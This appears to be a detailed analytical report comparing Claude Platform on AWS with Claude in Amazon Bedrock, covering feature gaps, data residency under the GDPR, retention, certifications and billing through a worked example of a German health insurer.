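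Customers who wanted managed agents through AWS had to use the Claude Platform on AWS until 1 December 2026, when AWS opened a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock. oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a Japanese report on the AWS notice, says that Anthropic built the new service and AWS runs it in 14 regions. The agent's inputs and outputs stay within AWS, and its tools and code run in the customer's own account. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) markets the new service to regulated industries.

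The preview removes one of the strongest reasons to choose Claude Platform on AWS over Bedrock, but it is only days old, and a company with an urgent production project may not want to depend on it. Anthropic says the other gaps remain for ordinary requests to Claude on bedrock-mantle.

### What was missing in June, and what still is

When the service was new, it lacked several things that direct customers had. Anthropic has since added some of them:

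| Capability | June 2026 | Current documentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managing workspaces through the Admin API | Yes | Yes |
| Usage and cost reports through an API | No | Yes |
| Managing members, invitations and API keys through the Admin API | No | No |
| Spending limits set by the customer | No | Yes |
| Automatic increases in rate limits | No | Yes |
| Fast mode | No | No |
| MCP tunnels | No | No |
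| Requests in OpenAI's format | No | No |
| Anthropic's programme for US health data (HIPAA) | No | No |

The Admin API lets a company's own software manage its Anthropic organisation. In June, only the workspace functions worked on AWS. Customers can now also use it to manage encryption keys, export performance data and retrieve usage and cost reports. The functions for members and API keys are still missing, but administrators handle both in AWS.

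Spending limits were the most important addition. In June, Anthropic told customers to rely on AWS's billing controls. The insurer can now set a monthly limit for the whole organisation or for a workspace, and requests fail when spending reaches it. The spending count can be about two hours behind, so an agent stuck in an expensive loop could exceed the limit before requests start to fail, and the insurer would pay for the excess.

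Fast mode is not available on AWS, and it is the missing feature that developers are most likely to notice. For a higher price, it makes Claude generate tokens faster, up to 2.5 times as fast for Fable 5.2. The extra speed matters when a programmer or call-centre worker is waiting for an answer, but hardly matters for overnight summaries. Buying through a cloud provider doesn't rule out fast mode, since Anthropic extended it for Opus 5.5 to services on Microsoft's and Google's clouds in October. Anthropic doesn't explain why AWS lacks it.

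The official list of gaps may also be incomplete. On 28 October, Anthropic raised the maximum request size from 32 MB to 128 MB, but its release notes list the increase only for the direct Claude API. The documentation for Claude Platform on AWS doesn't list this difference. An insurer that sends long scanned files should test a large one before moving to the platform.

### Did new models and features arrive on the same day?

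At the launch in May, Anthropic promised "all new features and betas shipping the same day" as on its own API. AWS made a similar promise for models and features. InfoQ's *Anthropic Launches Claude Platform on AWS* repeated the claim and quoted a computer scientist who said it "solves the usual enterprise cloud lag".

The promise has held for models. Anthropic's release notes list six models as available on the direct Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock on their launch dates: Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (28 September), Haiku 5.5 (7 October) and Fable 5.2 (9 November). The notes for three earlier models are less complete. The Fable 5 notes imply that it was available on Claude Platform on AWS on its release date, 9 June, but the Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 notes don't mention the service.

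Bedrock did just as well on these six dates, so early access to models is a weak reason to prefer Claude Platform on AWS. However, the notes give only one date per model, so they wouldn't show a delay of a few hours or a route that Anthropic added to the entry later. Bedrock also offered Fable 5.2 on only one of its two endpoints, and AWS's access conditions could keep some customers from using a new model immediately.

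Features have a worse record:

| Feature | Direct Claude API | Claude Platform on AWS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast mode for Opus 4.7 | 12 May | Never available |
| Self-hosted sandboxes for managed agents | 19 May | 29 May |
| Scheduled runs of managed agents | 9 June | 14 October |
| Stored memories in self-hosted sandboxes | 19 August | Not yet available |
| Message threads | 2 November | 2 November |

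Fast mode for Opus 4.7 appeared on the direct API one day after Anthropic made its promise. It was a research preview, so Anthropic might argue that it was neither a finished feature nor a beta. The 18 weeks that AWS customers waited for scheduled runs, which let an agent start work at a fixed time such as 2 a.m. every night, are harder to excuse. Two other agent features, webhooks and teams of several agents, were already on the direct API when Claude Platform on AWS launched, and AWS customers got them on 29 May.

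The gateway probably explains much of the pattern. It rejects types of request it doesn't recognise, so a feature that uses a new type needs a new entry and often a new IAM permission. Message threads and the automatic retry after a refusal both work through ordinary messages, which the gateway already accepts. Many release notes mention only "the Claude API", so it is unclear when AWS customers got those features.

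In June, Anthropic's documentation stated that models launched on both services "simultaneously". It now says they "typically" launch on the same day, and it also uses "typically" for features. A team that needs a new agent feature on a particular date should first confirm that it works on AWS.

### Rate limits, capacity and failover

Anthropic sets the rate limits on this service, so AWS's quota tools can't change them. Every new organisation begins in the Start tier, the lowest of three. Each tier has limits on tokens per minute and a monthly spending cap. If the insurer reaches the cap, its requests fail until the first day of the next month unless Anthropic moves it to a higher tier.

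A long history with Bedrock doesn't appear to raise a customer's starting limits on the Claude Platform. An insurer that processes 1,000 letters a minute on Bedrock under AWS's default quota still begins in the platform's Start tier. Anthropic now moves customers up automatically as they build a record of paid invoices, which it didn't do in June. But AWS sends those invoices monthly, after the usage, so a customer with heavy traffic can't wait for an automatic increase. Before the move, it should ask its Anthropic representative for higher limits and provide its peak tokens per minute for each model. Text that Claude reads from the prompt cache doesn't count toward the input limit, so an application that reuses the same long policy wording needs a limit lower than its total input traffic.

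Claude Platform on AWS has its own pool of computing capacity, separate from those of Bedrock and the direct Claude API. A surge of demand on Bedrock therefore shouldn't slow it down directly. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of any pool, so customers can't tell which is most likely to run short. One customer, OpenRouter, praised the service's uptime and speed in Anthropic's launch post, but Anthropic chose the quotation and gave no measurements with it.

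Separate pools allow failover, in which software switches to another service when the first stops responding. The insurer could run its summaries on Claude Platform on AWS and keep Bedrock as a backup. But both services depend on IAM, and Anthropic now uses AWS infrastructure for new workspaces, so a serious AWS outage could stop both. The direct Claude API would be a better backup against an IAM failure, though it would require another account and add another bill.

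To be ready for the switch, the software also needs credentials, model names and sufficient limits on both services, and it can use only features that both support. A request to summarize a letter can move easily, but Bedrock has no direct equivalent of Anthropic's code execution. Switching also changes which company processes the policyholder's data, so the insurer's lawyers need to approve both services in advance.

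Switching mid-conversation may also affect the answers. Recent Claude models return their reasoning in thinking blocks, which the software sends back with the next message. Blocks from Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic drops blocks from other accounts and still processes the request, so Claude would answer without its earlier reasoning. Moving new conversations to the backup and letting existing ones wait or start again is safer.

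### Moving an application from Bedrock

How much a developer has to rewrite depends on the Bedrock interface the application uses. The table shows the main differences, with addresses for the Oregon region:

| | From bedrock-mantle | From bedrock-runtime (InvokeModel or Converse) | To Claude Platform on AWS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address | `bedrock-mantle.us-west-2.api.aws` | `bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com` | `aws-external-anthropic.us-west-2.api.aws` |
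| Request format | Messages | InvokeModel or Converse | Messages |
| Service name in the signature | `bedrock-mantle` | `bedrock` | `aws-external-anthropic` |
| Python client | `AnthropicBedrockMantle` | `AnthropicBedrock` or AWS's own library | `AnthropicAWS` |
| Workspace ID | Not used | Not used | Required |

An application on bedrock-mantle already sends requests in Anthropic's format, so the text of each request can stay almost the same. For Opus 5.5, the developer changes the model name from `anthropic.claude-opus-5-5` to `claude-opus-5-5`, replaces the address and the client, and adds the workspace ID. The new client signs requests under the correct service name. For a small application, this could take an afternoon, plus testing.

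An application that uses InvokeModel or Converse needs more work. Its model names can include a routing prefix and, for some older models, a version number. With the US prefix, Opus 4.6 is `us.anthropic.claude-opus-4-6-v1` on bedrock-runtime and `claude-opus-4-6` on Claude Platform on AWS. The developer also has to rewrite the code that builds each request and reads each reply. If the application displays answers as Claude writes them, the code that receives the stream has to change too, because bedrock-runtime uses AWS's own streaming format.

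Administrators also need to update IAM policies, because those written for Bedrock don't grant access to the new service, and CloudTrail alerts, because those set to trigger on Bedrock calls won't trigger on calls to the new service. An application that depends on Guardrails or Knowledge Bases needs a replacement for each. The two services can run side by side, so the insurer can send the same letters to both and compare the summaries before it switches off the old connection.

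## Choosing between the two when data is sensitive

Suppose the insurer sells health cover in Germany. Its software runs in AWS's Frankfurt region and already uses Claude in Bedrock to summarise hospital bills and doctors' letters. The claims department now wants an agent that can open a file, check a treatment against the policy, run the calculation and draft a decision. Claude Platform on AWS has the hosted tools to do this. But the letters contain diagnoses, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data extra protection and restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe. The insurer's lawyers therefore have to approve the move to Claude Platform on AWS before its developers start.

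### The processor and the contract

Under the GDPR, the insurer decides how to use its policyholders' data and is responsible for that use. A company that handles the data on the insurer's behalf is a processor. AWS is the processor on Bedrock. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the processor for prompts and outputs, while AWS processes billing and identity data.

In June, AWS described the roles differently in its user guide, calling both companies "independent data processors" without dividing the work between them. The letter passes through AWS's gateway on its way to Anthropic, so AWS arguably does more than handle billing. The insurer has to tell its regulator and policyholders who handles their data, so it needs one written answer that both companies accept.

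The Claude Platform on AWS also has different contract terms. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' terms, recorded the section that AWS added to its Service Terms for the launch on 11 May. By using the platform, a customer accepts that Anthropic will process its content outside AWS "in a location of their choosing", and authorises AWS to transfer it. Anthropic's commercial terms, usage policy and data processing addendum apply, so the data protection agreement that the insurer signed with AWS years ago won't be enough. AWS may discontinue the platform at any time, and promises notice only where practicable.

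AWS may still share data about a Bedrock customer's usage with Anthropic. In an older version of its commercial terms for Bedrock, Anthropic said it received usage data from AWS, partly to check that customers followed its rules, but no customer content. AWS's terms, as ConductAtlas recorded them, allow AWS to tell a model's developer about a customer's usage, provided it doesn't share the customer's content. Anthropic could learn how heavily the insurer uses Claude, but not what is in a letter.

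### Why choosing Frankfurt doesn't keep Claude in Europe

AWS launched Claude Platform on AWS in seven European regions, including Frankfurt. But creating a workspace in Frankfurt determines only where the gateway, access rules and logs are located, as Anthropic noted in its June documentation. Anthropic chooses the data centre that runs Claude based on a separate setting, the inference geography.

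That setting has two values. "US" keeps inference in US data centres and costs 10% more. "Global", the default, lets Anthropic use any of its data centres worldwide. A global request from Frankfurt might run in Europe, but the insurer can't require it. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes a response field that reports where inference ran, but the insurer sees it only after the letter has been processed, too late to prevent a transfer.

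An administrator can restrict a whole workspace to one geography. Even for a European company, however, the strictest control available guarantees that the data goes to the United States.

No European option existed in November 2026. A separate setting controls where data is stored and where Anthropic converts images and runs code. Its only value is "US", and a customer can't change it after creating the workspace. Anthropic doesn't explain how this setting applies to a workspace tied to Frankfurt, so the insurer would have to ask where its files would be stored.

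For workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic processes requests, runs the models and stores content on AWS infrastructure. Older workspaces may still use computers elsewhere. Anthropic rents and operates this AWS infrastructure, so it remains the processor, and content in an AWS data centre can still be outside the AWS boundary. The two geographies are the same as before.

Bedrock's geographic routing offers a European option. AWS's *Claude Opus 5* lists an EU inference profile, a version of the model name that begins with `eu.` and selects that routing. A company with research data in Ireland asked on AWS's community forum whether the equivalent profile for Sonnet 5 sent prompts to Anthropic. In *Amazon Bedrock*, an expert replied that it didn't, and that processing stayed within the geography.

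The insurer has to check this for each model. AWS launched Fable 5.1, for example, with only US and global profiles. Anthropic lists the EU option for London and Zurich, which are outside the European Union, so a company that must keep its requests inside the EU should check where its profile can send them.

A rule that names a single city is harder to meet. AWS's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) described a US-based company that wanted its engineers to use Claude only if the model ran in London. AWS staff first tried bedrock-mantle, but ran into a limitation and went back to the older Invoke interface.

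Other AWS products that use Bedrock internally need a separate check. ConductAtlas' *Cross-Region Inference Content Processing* quotes a clause from AWS's terms that allows these products to run inference in whichever region AWS considers best.

### What Anthropic stores

Under zero data retention, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the answer. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS have to request this from their Anthropic representative, and Anthropic turns it on separately for each organisation. Since signing up through AWS always creates a new organisation, an insurer that already has zero data retention on a direct account must request it again for the new one.

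What happens without it is unclear. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that Anthropic doesn't retain conversations by default, but later calls the standard setting "30-day retention". Until Anthropic confirms otherwise in writing, the insurer should assume 30 days.

Zero data retention also covers some features and not others, and most of the features an agent needs are among those it doesn't cover:

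| Feature | Eligible for zero data retention | What Anthropic keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary messages | Yes | Nothing after the answer |
| Web search | Yes, in its basic form | Nothing after the answer |
| Code execution | No | Container data, for up to 30 days |
| Batch processing | No | Jobs and results, for 29 days |
| Files API | No | Files, until the customer deletes them or they expire |
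| Claude Managed Agents | No, unless self-hosted | Session transcripts, until the customer deletes them |

Anthropic doesn't block the ineligible features. If a developer runs code on a medical file, the request succeeds without any warning that the data falls outside the arrangement. An administrator can use IAM to deny some of these features, such as batches, and Anthropic publishes a sample policy for sensitive workspaces. But if the insurer blocks stored files, hosted code and managed agents, it has little reason to move.

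The exception for self-hosted agents could solve this, because the customer then stores the transcripts itself. AWS customers can use self-hosted sandboxes, but Anthropic doesn't state whether that is enough to qualify, or whether it offers the exception on AWS.

Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it. A health insurer's letters describe overdoses, self-harm and infectious diseases, so they could realistically trigger false alarms. Zero data retention also doesn't cover work that staff do in the Claude Console. The insurer can encrypt stored content with its own AWS key, which gives it more control over that content but doesn't change who processes it.

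### What AWS stores, and the terms for Fable

On Bedrock, the insurer can get zero data retention without asking Anthropic. AWS released Opus 5 there with zero data retention as the default (AWS, 2026). A customer can also set a retention mode for each region. In `none` mode, AWS stores no prompts or answers, and Bedrock blocks any model that requires storage. An administrator can use a policy from AWS to prevent every team in the company from choosing another mode.

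Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are the generally available Claude models with their own terms. Anthropic calls these and the restricted Mythos versions Covered Models because it considers them more dangerous if misused. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, some misuse shows up only across many requests, so Anthropic's safety systems need a stored record to search. The record is therefore kept for 30 days on every platform, by AWS on Bedrock and by Anthropic on Claude Platform on AWS. If a Bedrock request crosses regions, AWS stores the record in the region where the model ran, so a global profile could leave a policyholder's letter stored on another continent for 30 days.

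In June, Fable 5 customers on Bedrock had to let AWS share this data with Anthropic. AWS has since dropped the requirement. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that on 2 September AWS deleted the sentence in which customers instructed it to transfer their content to Anthropic, but ConductAtlas still warned that opting in would send content to Anthropic. AWS's current documentation contradicts that warning and is the better guide because AWS runs the service.

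However, AWS says that it doesn't share content with model developers "today", and it still accepts the old setting, `provider_data_share`. An insurer that turned this on in June still gives a permission that AWS doesn't currently use. Changing the setting to `aws_review` withdraws that permission, and Fable still works.

Regulated companies objected to the retention rule, and Anthropic partly gave way. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the company discussed the problem with more than 100 enterprise customers. In response, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme will let eligible customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. The GDPR allows companies to store such data for a legitimate purpose and a limited time, though a health insurer would have to justify doing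 so. Willing goes too far in suggesting that the law rules out storage.

Until the programme is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention on both services. The offer covers internal use only, which probably includes a tool for claims staff but may exclude a chatbot for policyholders. On Bedrock it ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS plans to store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. The offer is therefore a poor basis for the design of a project that an insurer starts in December.

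### Which certifications cover each service

The certifications that apply depend on who operates the service. According to AWS's guide for startups, Bedrock comes under AWS's compliance programme, which includes the international security standard ISO 27001 and the SOC 1, 2 and 3 audit reports. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS rely on Anthropic's SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor tests how security controls worked over a period of time.

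Three US requirements often come up in comparisons of the two services. HIPAA is the federal law on health information. FedRAMP High is the strictest of the main levels in the federal government's security programme for cloud services. Impact Levels 4 and 5 are the Defense Department's categories for sensitive unclassified data.

| Requirement | Claude in Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS |
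| --- | --- | --- |
| HIPAA | Eligible, according to AWS's 2026 startup guide | Not available in June or November 2026 |
| FedRAMP High | Covered, according to the same guide | Anthropic sent buyers to Bedrock in June and November 2026 |
| Impact Levels 4 and 5 | Anthropic recommended Bedrock in June and November 2026 | Anthropic sent buyers to Bedrock in June and November 2026 |

These are the dates of the companies' documentation, which doesn't give the dates of the authorisations. A US agency would need to check the official listing for the exact region and model.

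Claude Platform on AWS lacks the HIPAA-ready service that Anthropic offers on the direct Claude API, where a customer can accept the necessary contract online. An American health insurer could therefore send patient data through Bedrock or the direct API, but not through Claude Platform on AWS.

None of the three is decisive for a German insurer, whose auditors are more likely to ask for ISO 27001 and the SOC reports. The auditors should check whether Anthropic's report covers the AWS route.

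### Does the AWS name mislead buyers?

*Claude Platform on AWS vs Bedrock*, a May post by CloudYali, a company that sells cloud cost tools, compares the services by who receives the data, who controls access, and who sends the bill. On Bedrock, AWS does all three, and on the direct Claude API, Anthropic does. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS controls access and sends the bill, but Anthropic receives the data. CloudYali argued that purchasing and security teams were celebrating the familiar sign-in and invoice while few people looked carefully at the data.

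CloudYali was mainly worried about cost reports, but the argument is stronger for privacy, where a mistake can do more harm than the money lost by misunderstanding an invoice. A health insurer that misidentifies its data processor may have sent thousands of diagnoses to a company its policyholders don't know about.

AWS's marketing makes it easier to assume, mistakenly, that AWS is protecting the data as usual. On its product page in July, AWS told customers they could "leverage AWS security" and avoid separate contracts. The service also has an AWS console page, an address ending in `api.aws` and a region called Frankfurt, so a longtime AWS user could reasonably make this mistake.

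Both companies did, however, disclose the arrangement repeatedly. AWS's launch notice says that Anthropic operates the service outside the AWS security boundary and that it is meant for customers without regional data residency requirements. The Q&A on the July product page repeats the point and lists Anthropic's terms. In June, the sign-up page carried a notice that Anthropic would process the customer's content outside AWS. Anthropic's launch post directed companies with strict residency rules to Bedrock. The word "external" in the service's technical name, `aws-external-anthropic`, also hints at the arrangement.

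Only one administrator sees the sign-up notice, and only once. A developer who joins the claims team six months later sees an AWS login and a Frankfurt address, and may never read Anthropic's terms. CloudYali's criticism is therefore a fair prediction of the mistakes buyers will make, but it is hard to argue that either company hid anything. AWS should drop the promise of no separate contracts, because answers further down the same page contradict it.

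### What the insurer should do

The insurer should keep its medical claims on Bedrock, mainly because Bedrock can guarantee that a letter stays in Europe and Claude Platform on AWS can't. The GDPR doesn't ban transfers to the United States outright, so the lawyers might be able to justify one, but they would have to defend sending health data there when a European route was available. In return, the insurer would get tools that mostly fall outside zero data retention. Opus 5 with the EU profile and the `none` retention mode is a sensible starting point.

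The insurer should try the preview of Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock for its agent, using invented claims. Before the insurer uses real claims, AWS needs to confirm whether both the agent and the model can stay in the EU, how long it keeps session transcripts, and whether its certifications cover a preview. If the department can't wait, its developers can build a simpler agent with ordinary Bedrock calls and run the tools in the insurer's own AWS account. This takes more work but adds no new data processor.

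Claude Platform on AWS is still useful for work that involves no policyholder data, such as researching published treatment guidelines or testing software with made-up patients. The insurer should set it up in a separate AWS account, so that the claims software has no credentials for it.

This advice would change if Claude Platform on AWS offered a European geography for both inference and storage, and Anthropic confirmed that self-hosted agents on AWS qualify for zero data retention. The platform would then be a serious candidate, and the lawyers would mainly have to decide whether to accept Anthropic as a processor. A company that already allows US processing, and whose data is less sensitive than diagnoses, could reasonably choose it now.

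If the insurer needed Fable, that alone would not be a reason to choose one service over the other, because the 30-day retention applies to both, but the insurer would first have to find a version with an EU profile. If its regulator required the data to stay in Germany, it could not use either service for the newer models, since Bedrock has no single-region routing for them in Frankfurt. It would then have to ask AWS whether Claude was available through AWS AI Factories, the AI infrastructure that AWS installs and operates in customers' own data centres.

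## What a customer pays and how it counts toward AWS commitments

AWS says in its guide for startups that Claude has the same list price per token on all three routes. Amazon keeps a share of what customers pay through AWS, but customers don't pay extra for that. The insurer's costs can still differ between routes because some discounts aren't available on every route, and because spending through AWS can count toward an AWS commitment the insurer has already made.

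### One month's bill on each route

Suppose the insurer sends 500 million input tokens to Claude Opus 5.5 in a month and gets back 100 million output tokens. That is about 250,000 letters of 2,000 tokens, each with a 400-token summary. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so the input and output cost $2,000 each. The total is $4,000, or 1.6 cents a letter.

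On Claude Platform on AWS, this charge appears as Claude Consumption Units (CCUs). Every hour, Anthropic prices the customer's usage in dollars, subtracts any negotiated discount, converts the rest at one cent per CCU and reports the number of CCUs to AWS Marketplace. The $4,000 becomes 400,000 CCUs, which AWS adds to the customer's monthly bill along with any tax. Customers can't buy CCUs in advance, and according to AWS's *Billing*, the price of a CCU never changes.

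With the 10% surcharge for US-only inference, the bill comes to $4,400, or 440,000 CCUs. The direct Claude API has the same surcharge. AWS sets its own regional prices on Bedrock, but the increase is similar. CloudZero (2026), a company that sells cost-tracking software, lists Opus 5.5 there at $4 and $20 with global routing and 10% more with restricted routing.

| Route | Global routing | Restricted routing | What the bill shows |
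| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct Claude API | $4,000 | $4,400 (US only) | Dollars owed to Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | $4,000 | $4,400 (US only) | One line of 400,000 or 440,000 CCUs |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock | $4,000 | $4,400 (one area or region) | Separate lines for each model and type of token |

The German insurer, which needs Bedrock's EU routing for its medical letters, would pay the $4,400. Price comparisons that make Bedrock look more expensive have probably used this price for restricted routing. In August, for example, the cloud cost tracker Vantage put Opus 5 at $9.90 per million tokens on Bedrock, exactly 10% more than the $9.00 on the two routes that Anthropic runs.

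Batch processing can make a much larger difference. Anthropic halves its token prices for batches of work that don't need an immediate response, so an insurer that summarised all its letters overnight would pay $2,000 on the direct API or Claude Platform on AWS. CloudZero says that Bedrock's batch service works only with older models. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in force from 27 May, is consistent with this, as it lists Bedrock batch prices for Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7 or 4.8. An insurer that wants Opus 5.5 and EU routing may therefore pay $4,400 on Bedrock for work that would cost $2,000 in batches on the other two services.

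Prompt caching is available on all three routes, though not necessarily in every Bedrock region. Reading a token from the cache costs 5% of the normal input price on Opus 5.5. If 60% of the insurer's input were policy wording that Claude read from the cache, the bill would fall from $4,000 to $2,860, plus the cost of storing the wording in the cache.

Anthropic charges separately for its hosted tools on the direct API and Claude Platform on AWS. Web search costs $10 per 1,000 searches, and a managed agent costs $0.08 for each hour it runs. A thousand searches and 500 agent hours would add $50 to a month's bill. The agent's tokens are likely to cost far more, and they don't qualify for the batch discount.

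A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower bill. Opus 5.5 is priced 20% below Opus 4.6, which costs $5 and $25 per million tokens, but CloudZero says that Claude models from 4.7 onward split the same text into about 30% more tokens. On that estimate, the insurer's $4,000 of work on Opus 5.5 would cost about $3,850 on Opus 4.6. The insurer should count the tokens in a sample of its own letters before it budgets for a change of model.

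### How a commitment can make Claude cheaper

An AWS spending commitment lasts one to five years, according to Cloud Commitment Advisory's *Including AWS Marketplace in Your EDP Discount* (2026). A customer that spends less than it promised generally has to pay AWS the difference. When a purchase counts toward the total, suppliers say it "retires" part of the commitment.

Suppose the insurer has committed to spend $10 million with AWS in the year ending in December. In October, its finance department expects the company to spend $9.94 million, which is $60,000 too little. The claims department wants to use Claude five times as much for the last three months of the year, at $20,000 a month.

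| Cost for the year | Claude through AWS | Claude from Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other AWS services | $9,940,000 | $9,940,000 |
| Claude | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Payment for the shortfall | $0 | $60,000 |
| Total | $10,000,000 | $10,060,000 |

The extra Claude usage is in effect free if the insurer buys it through AWS, because it would have owed AWS the $60,000 anyway. The insurer saves money this way only up to the size of the shortfall, and only if it has a use for Claude. If it were already going to spend $10.5 million on other AWS services, buying Claude through AWS would save it nothing this year. The purchases might still help it justify a larger commitment, and a larger discount, when it next negotiates.

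AWS bills for Claude Platform on AWS after the month ends, so the $20,000 for December might count toward the following year's commitment. The insurer should ask AWS whether the date of use or the date of billing decides this before it relies on a purchase late in the year.

The size of the shortfall also depends on how AWS measures spending, and advisers disagree about this. Redress Compliance, which advises companies on software contracts, reads AWS's terms as counting spending before the customer's discount. It reports that nOps, a cloud cost company, says AWS counts spending after the discount. If the $9.94 million were the price before a 10% discount, the insurer would be $60,000 short if AWS counted spending before the discount and more than $1 million short if it counted spending afterward. Redress Compliance recommends agreeing on the definition in writing before negotiating the discount.

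CloudYali says that AWS's contract discounts don't apply to Claude's token charges on any route. Atonement Licensing (2026), another adviser, treats this as a hidden cost of Marketplace purchases in general. In its example, a customer with a 20% discount pays the full $1 million for a Marketplace product, when the same amount of AWS services would have cost $800,000. This comparison is misleading for Claude, because AWS storage and servers can't replace it. The customer's alternative is to buy Claude from Anthropic at the same list price, but that spending wouldn't count toward the AWS commitment.

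### Does every dollar count?

At the launch in May, Anthropic said the AWS invoice "fully retires against existing commitments". CloudYali pointed out that AWS's pages didn't repeat this, and advised customers to get the percentage in writing. AWS's startup guide now says that spending on Claude Platform on AWS retires existing commitments, but leaves out "fully".

To count toward an AWS commitment, a Marketplace product must run entirely on AWS infrastructure, which AWS marks with a "Deployed on AWS" badge. AWS Marketplace's *Claude Platform* has the badge. In June, that would have been hard to reconcile with Anthropic's warning that inference might run on its "primary cloud" and that data might not reside in AWS. It makes more sense now that Anthropic runs new workspaces on AWS infrastructure. PointFive, a cloud cost company, says that AWS decides whether a purchase qualifies by the invoice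 date, so if a product stops qualifying, later invoices won't count even if it qualified when the customer signed the contract.

AWS also usually caps how much Marketplace spending can count toward a commitment. From 2022, AWS let the full price of an eligible purchase count, but nOps says that Marketplace purchases could generally make up no more than 25% of the commitment. Redress Compliance still describes 25% as a hard annual ceiling. A cap is compatible with Anthropic's word "fully", since every dollar could count in full until the customer reaches the limit.

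Neither Anthropic nor AWS says Claude Platform on AWS is exempt, so a customer should assume the cap applies unless its contract has different terms. On a $10 million commitment, the cap would be $2.5 million a year for all Marketplace products together. The insurer's $4,000 a month is far below that. But a company that spent $4 million a year on Claude could count at most $2.5 million of it, and less if it also bought security or database software through Marketplace. Cloud Commitment Advisory says customers can negotiate how Marketplace purchases count, which is worth doing before Claude becomes a large expense.

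Using Bedrock may not avoid the cap. Anthropic says Bedrock is billed as a native AWS service, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that Anthropic is the seller of its models there and that customers accept Anthropic's terms by using them. Redress Compliance notes that models from outside sellers can appear on the bill as Marketplace charges. It suggests checking a month of billing data to see whether AWS labelled each charge as Bedrock or Marketplace. A customer close to its cap should check this before counting on a move to Bedrock to help.

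On its marketing page *Claude on AWS*, Anthropic also offers "dual commitment retirement" on Claude Platform on AWS. The page doesn't explain "dual", and neither company's billing documentation uses the phrase. It most likely means that one payment counts toward both the customer's AWS commitment and a separate commitment to Anthropic. Antrophic Negotiations, an adviser not connected to Anthropic, says that direct purchases count toward an Anthropic commitment and purchases through a cloud provider count toward a commitment to that provider. Counting toward both would benefit a customer that has promised to spend money with both companies.

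The phrase could also mean only that Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock both count toward an AWS commitment. This is less likely, because Anthropic uses the phrase to describe Claude Platform on AWS alone. Either way, a buyer shouldn't assign any value to "dual" until Anthropic defines it in the contract.

### Private offers and the Bedrock discount

Large customers of Claude Platform on AWS negotiate a discount with Anthropic and receive it as a private offer. During sign-up, the AWS console checks for an offer and, if it finds one, prompts the customer to accept it.

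The discount reduces the number of CCUs. If the insurer negotiated 10% off, its $4,000 of usage would become 360,000 CCUs instead of 400,000, and it would pay $3,600. Presumably only the $3,600 would count toward its AWS commitment.

A Bedrock discount doesn't automatically carry over to the Claude Platform on AWS. The two services have separate subscriptions, and AWS meters Bedrock while Anthropic meters the platform. Anthropic therefore needs an offer for the platform before it can apply a lower price. Anthropic tells customers who have a Bedrock private offer to contact their account representative before they sign up.

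Anthropic also won't apply a discount to usage from before the customer accepted the new offer. It doesn't say why, but the billing method may explain it. Anthropic applies the discount before it converts each hour's usage into CCUs, and by the time a late offer arrives, it has already reported those units to AWS at a fixed price. The Marketplace listing also rules out refunds. Accepting a 10% offer two weeks late would cost the insurer about $200 and a company that spends $400,000 a month about $20,000, so the larger company has good reason to wait for the offer before clicking "Sign up".

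### Keeping the bill under control

Anthropic's monthly spending limits now work on Claude Platform on AWS but not on Bedrock, where customers have to build their own limit with AWS's tools. Bedrock's quotas are too high to serve as a spending limit. At the default quota of 2 million input tokens a minute, a faulty program could run up charges of $8 a minute for uncached input to Opus 5.5, or about $11,500 a day, not counting output.

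The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place* described an AWS user who received a $30,000 bill after using Claude on Bedrock. AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection tool, which looks for unusual spending, doesn't cover Marketplace charges, and the user's Claude charges were billed through Marketplace. The Register noted that AWS's documentation mentioned this exclusion but didn't make clear that Claude on Bedrock was a Marketplace charge. An AWS spokesperson said that another tool, AWS Budgets, does cover Bedrock spending billed through Marketplace.

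AWS Budgets sends alerts when spending passes amounts the customer has chosen, but it doesn't stop the spending, and the billing data behind an alert can be hours old. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs*, a guide on AWS's community site, explains how to cut off access automatically. An administrator gives each team its own labelled version of the model, called an application inference profile, and sets a budget for each label. A small program cuts off a team's access when the team's spending reaches its budget. The insurer should test this with a budget of a few dollars, since a mistake in the program would otherwise show up only in an emergency.

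Bedrock makes it easier to find out who spent the money. CloudYali says AWS lists input, output, cache reads and cache writes separately for each model, and customers can divide the costs by team or by the identity that made the call. Claude Platform on AWS appears on the bill as a single CCU line. Workspace tags can help divide that charge between departments, but finance has to open the Claude Console to see which model caused an increase.

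### Who gains nothing by buying through AWS

A company without an AWS commitment pays the same list price on every route, so it saves nothing by going through AWS. AWS advises startups that already use its services to choose Claude Platform on AWS by default. For a startup with no commitment, the only benefits are the shared login, audit records and invoice. These may be worth having, but a small team that already has an Anthropic account would have to set up a second organisation to get them, and would lose fast mode.

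A company that will easily meet its commitment with other AWS services is in much the same position, unless it wants to negotiate a larger commitment. The same is true of a company that has already reached its Marketplace cap for the year.

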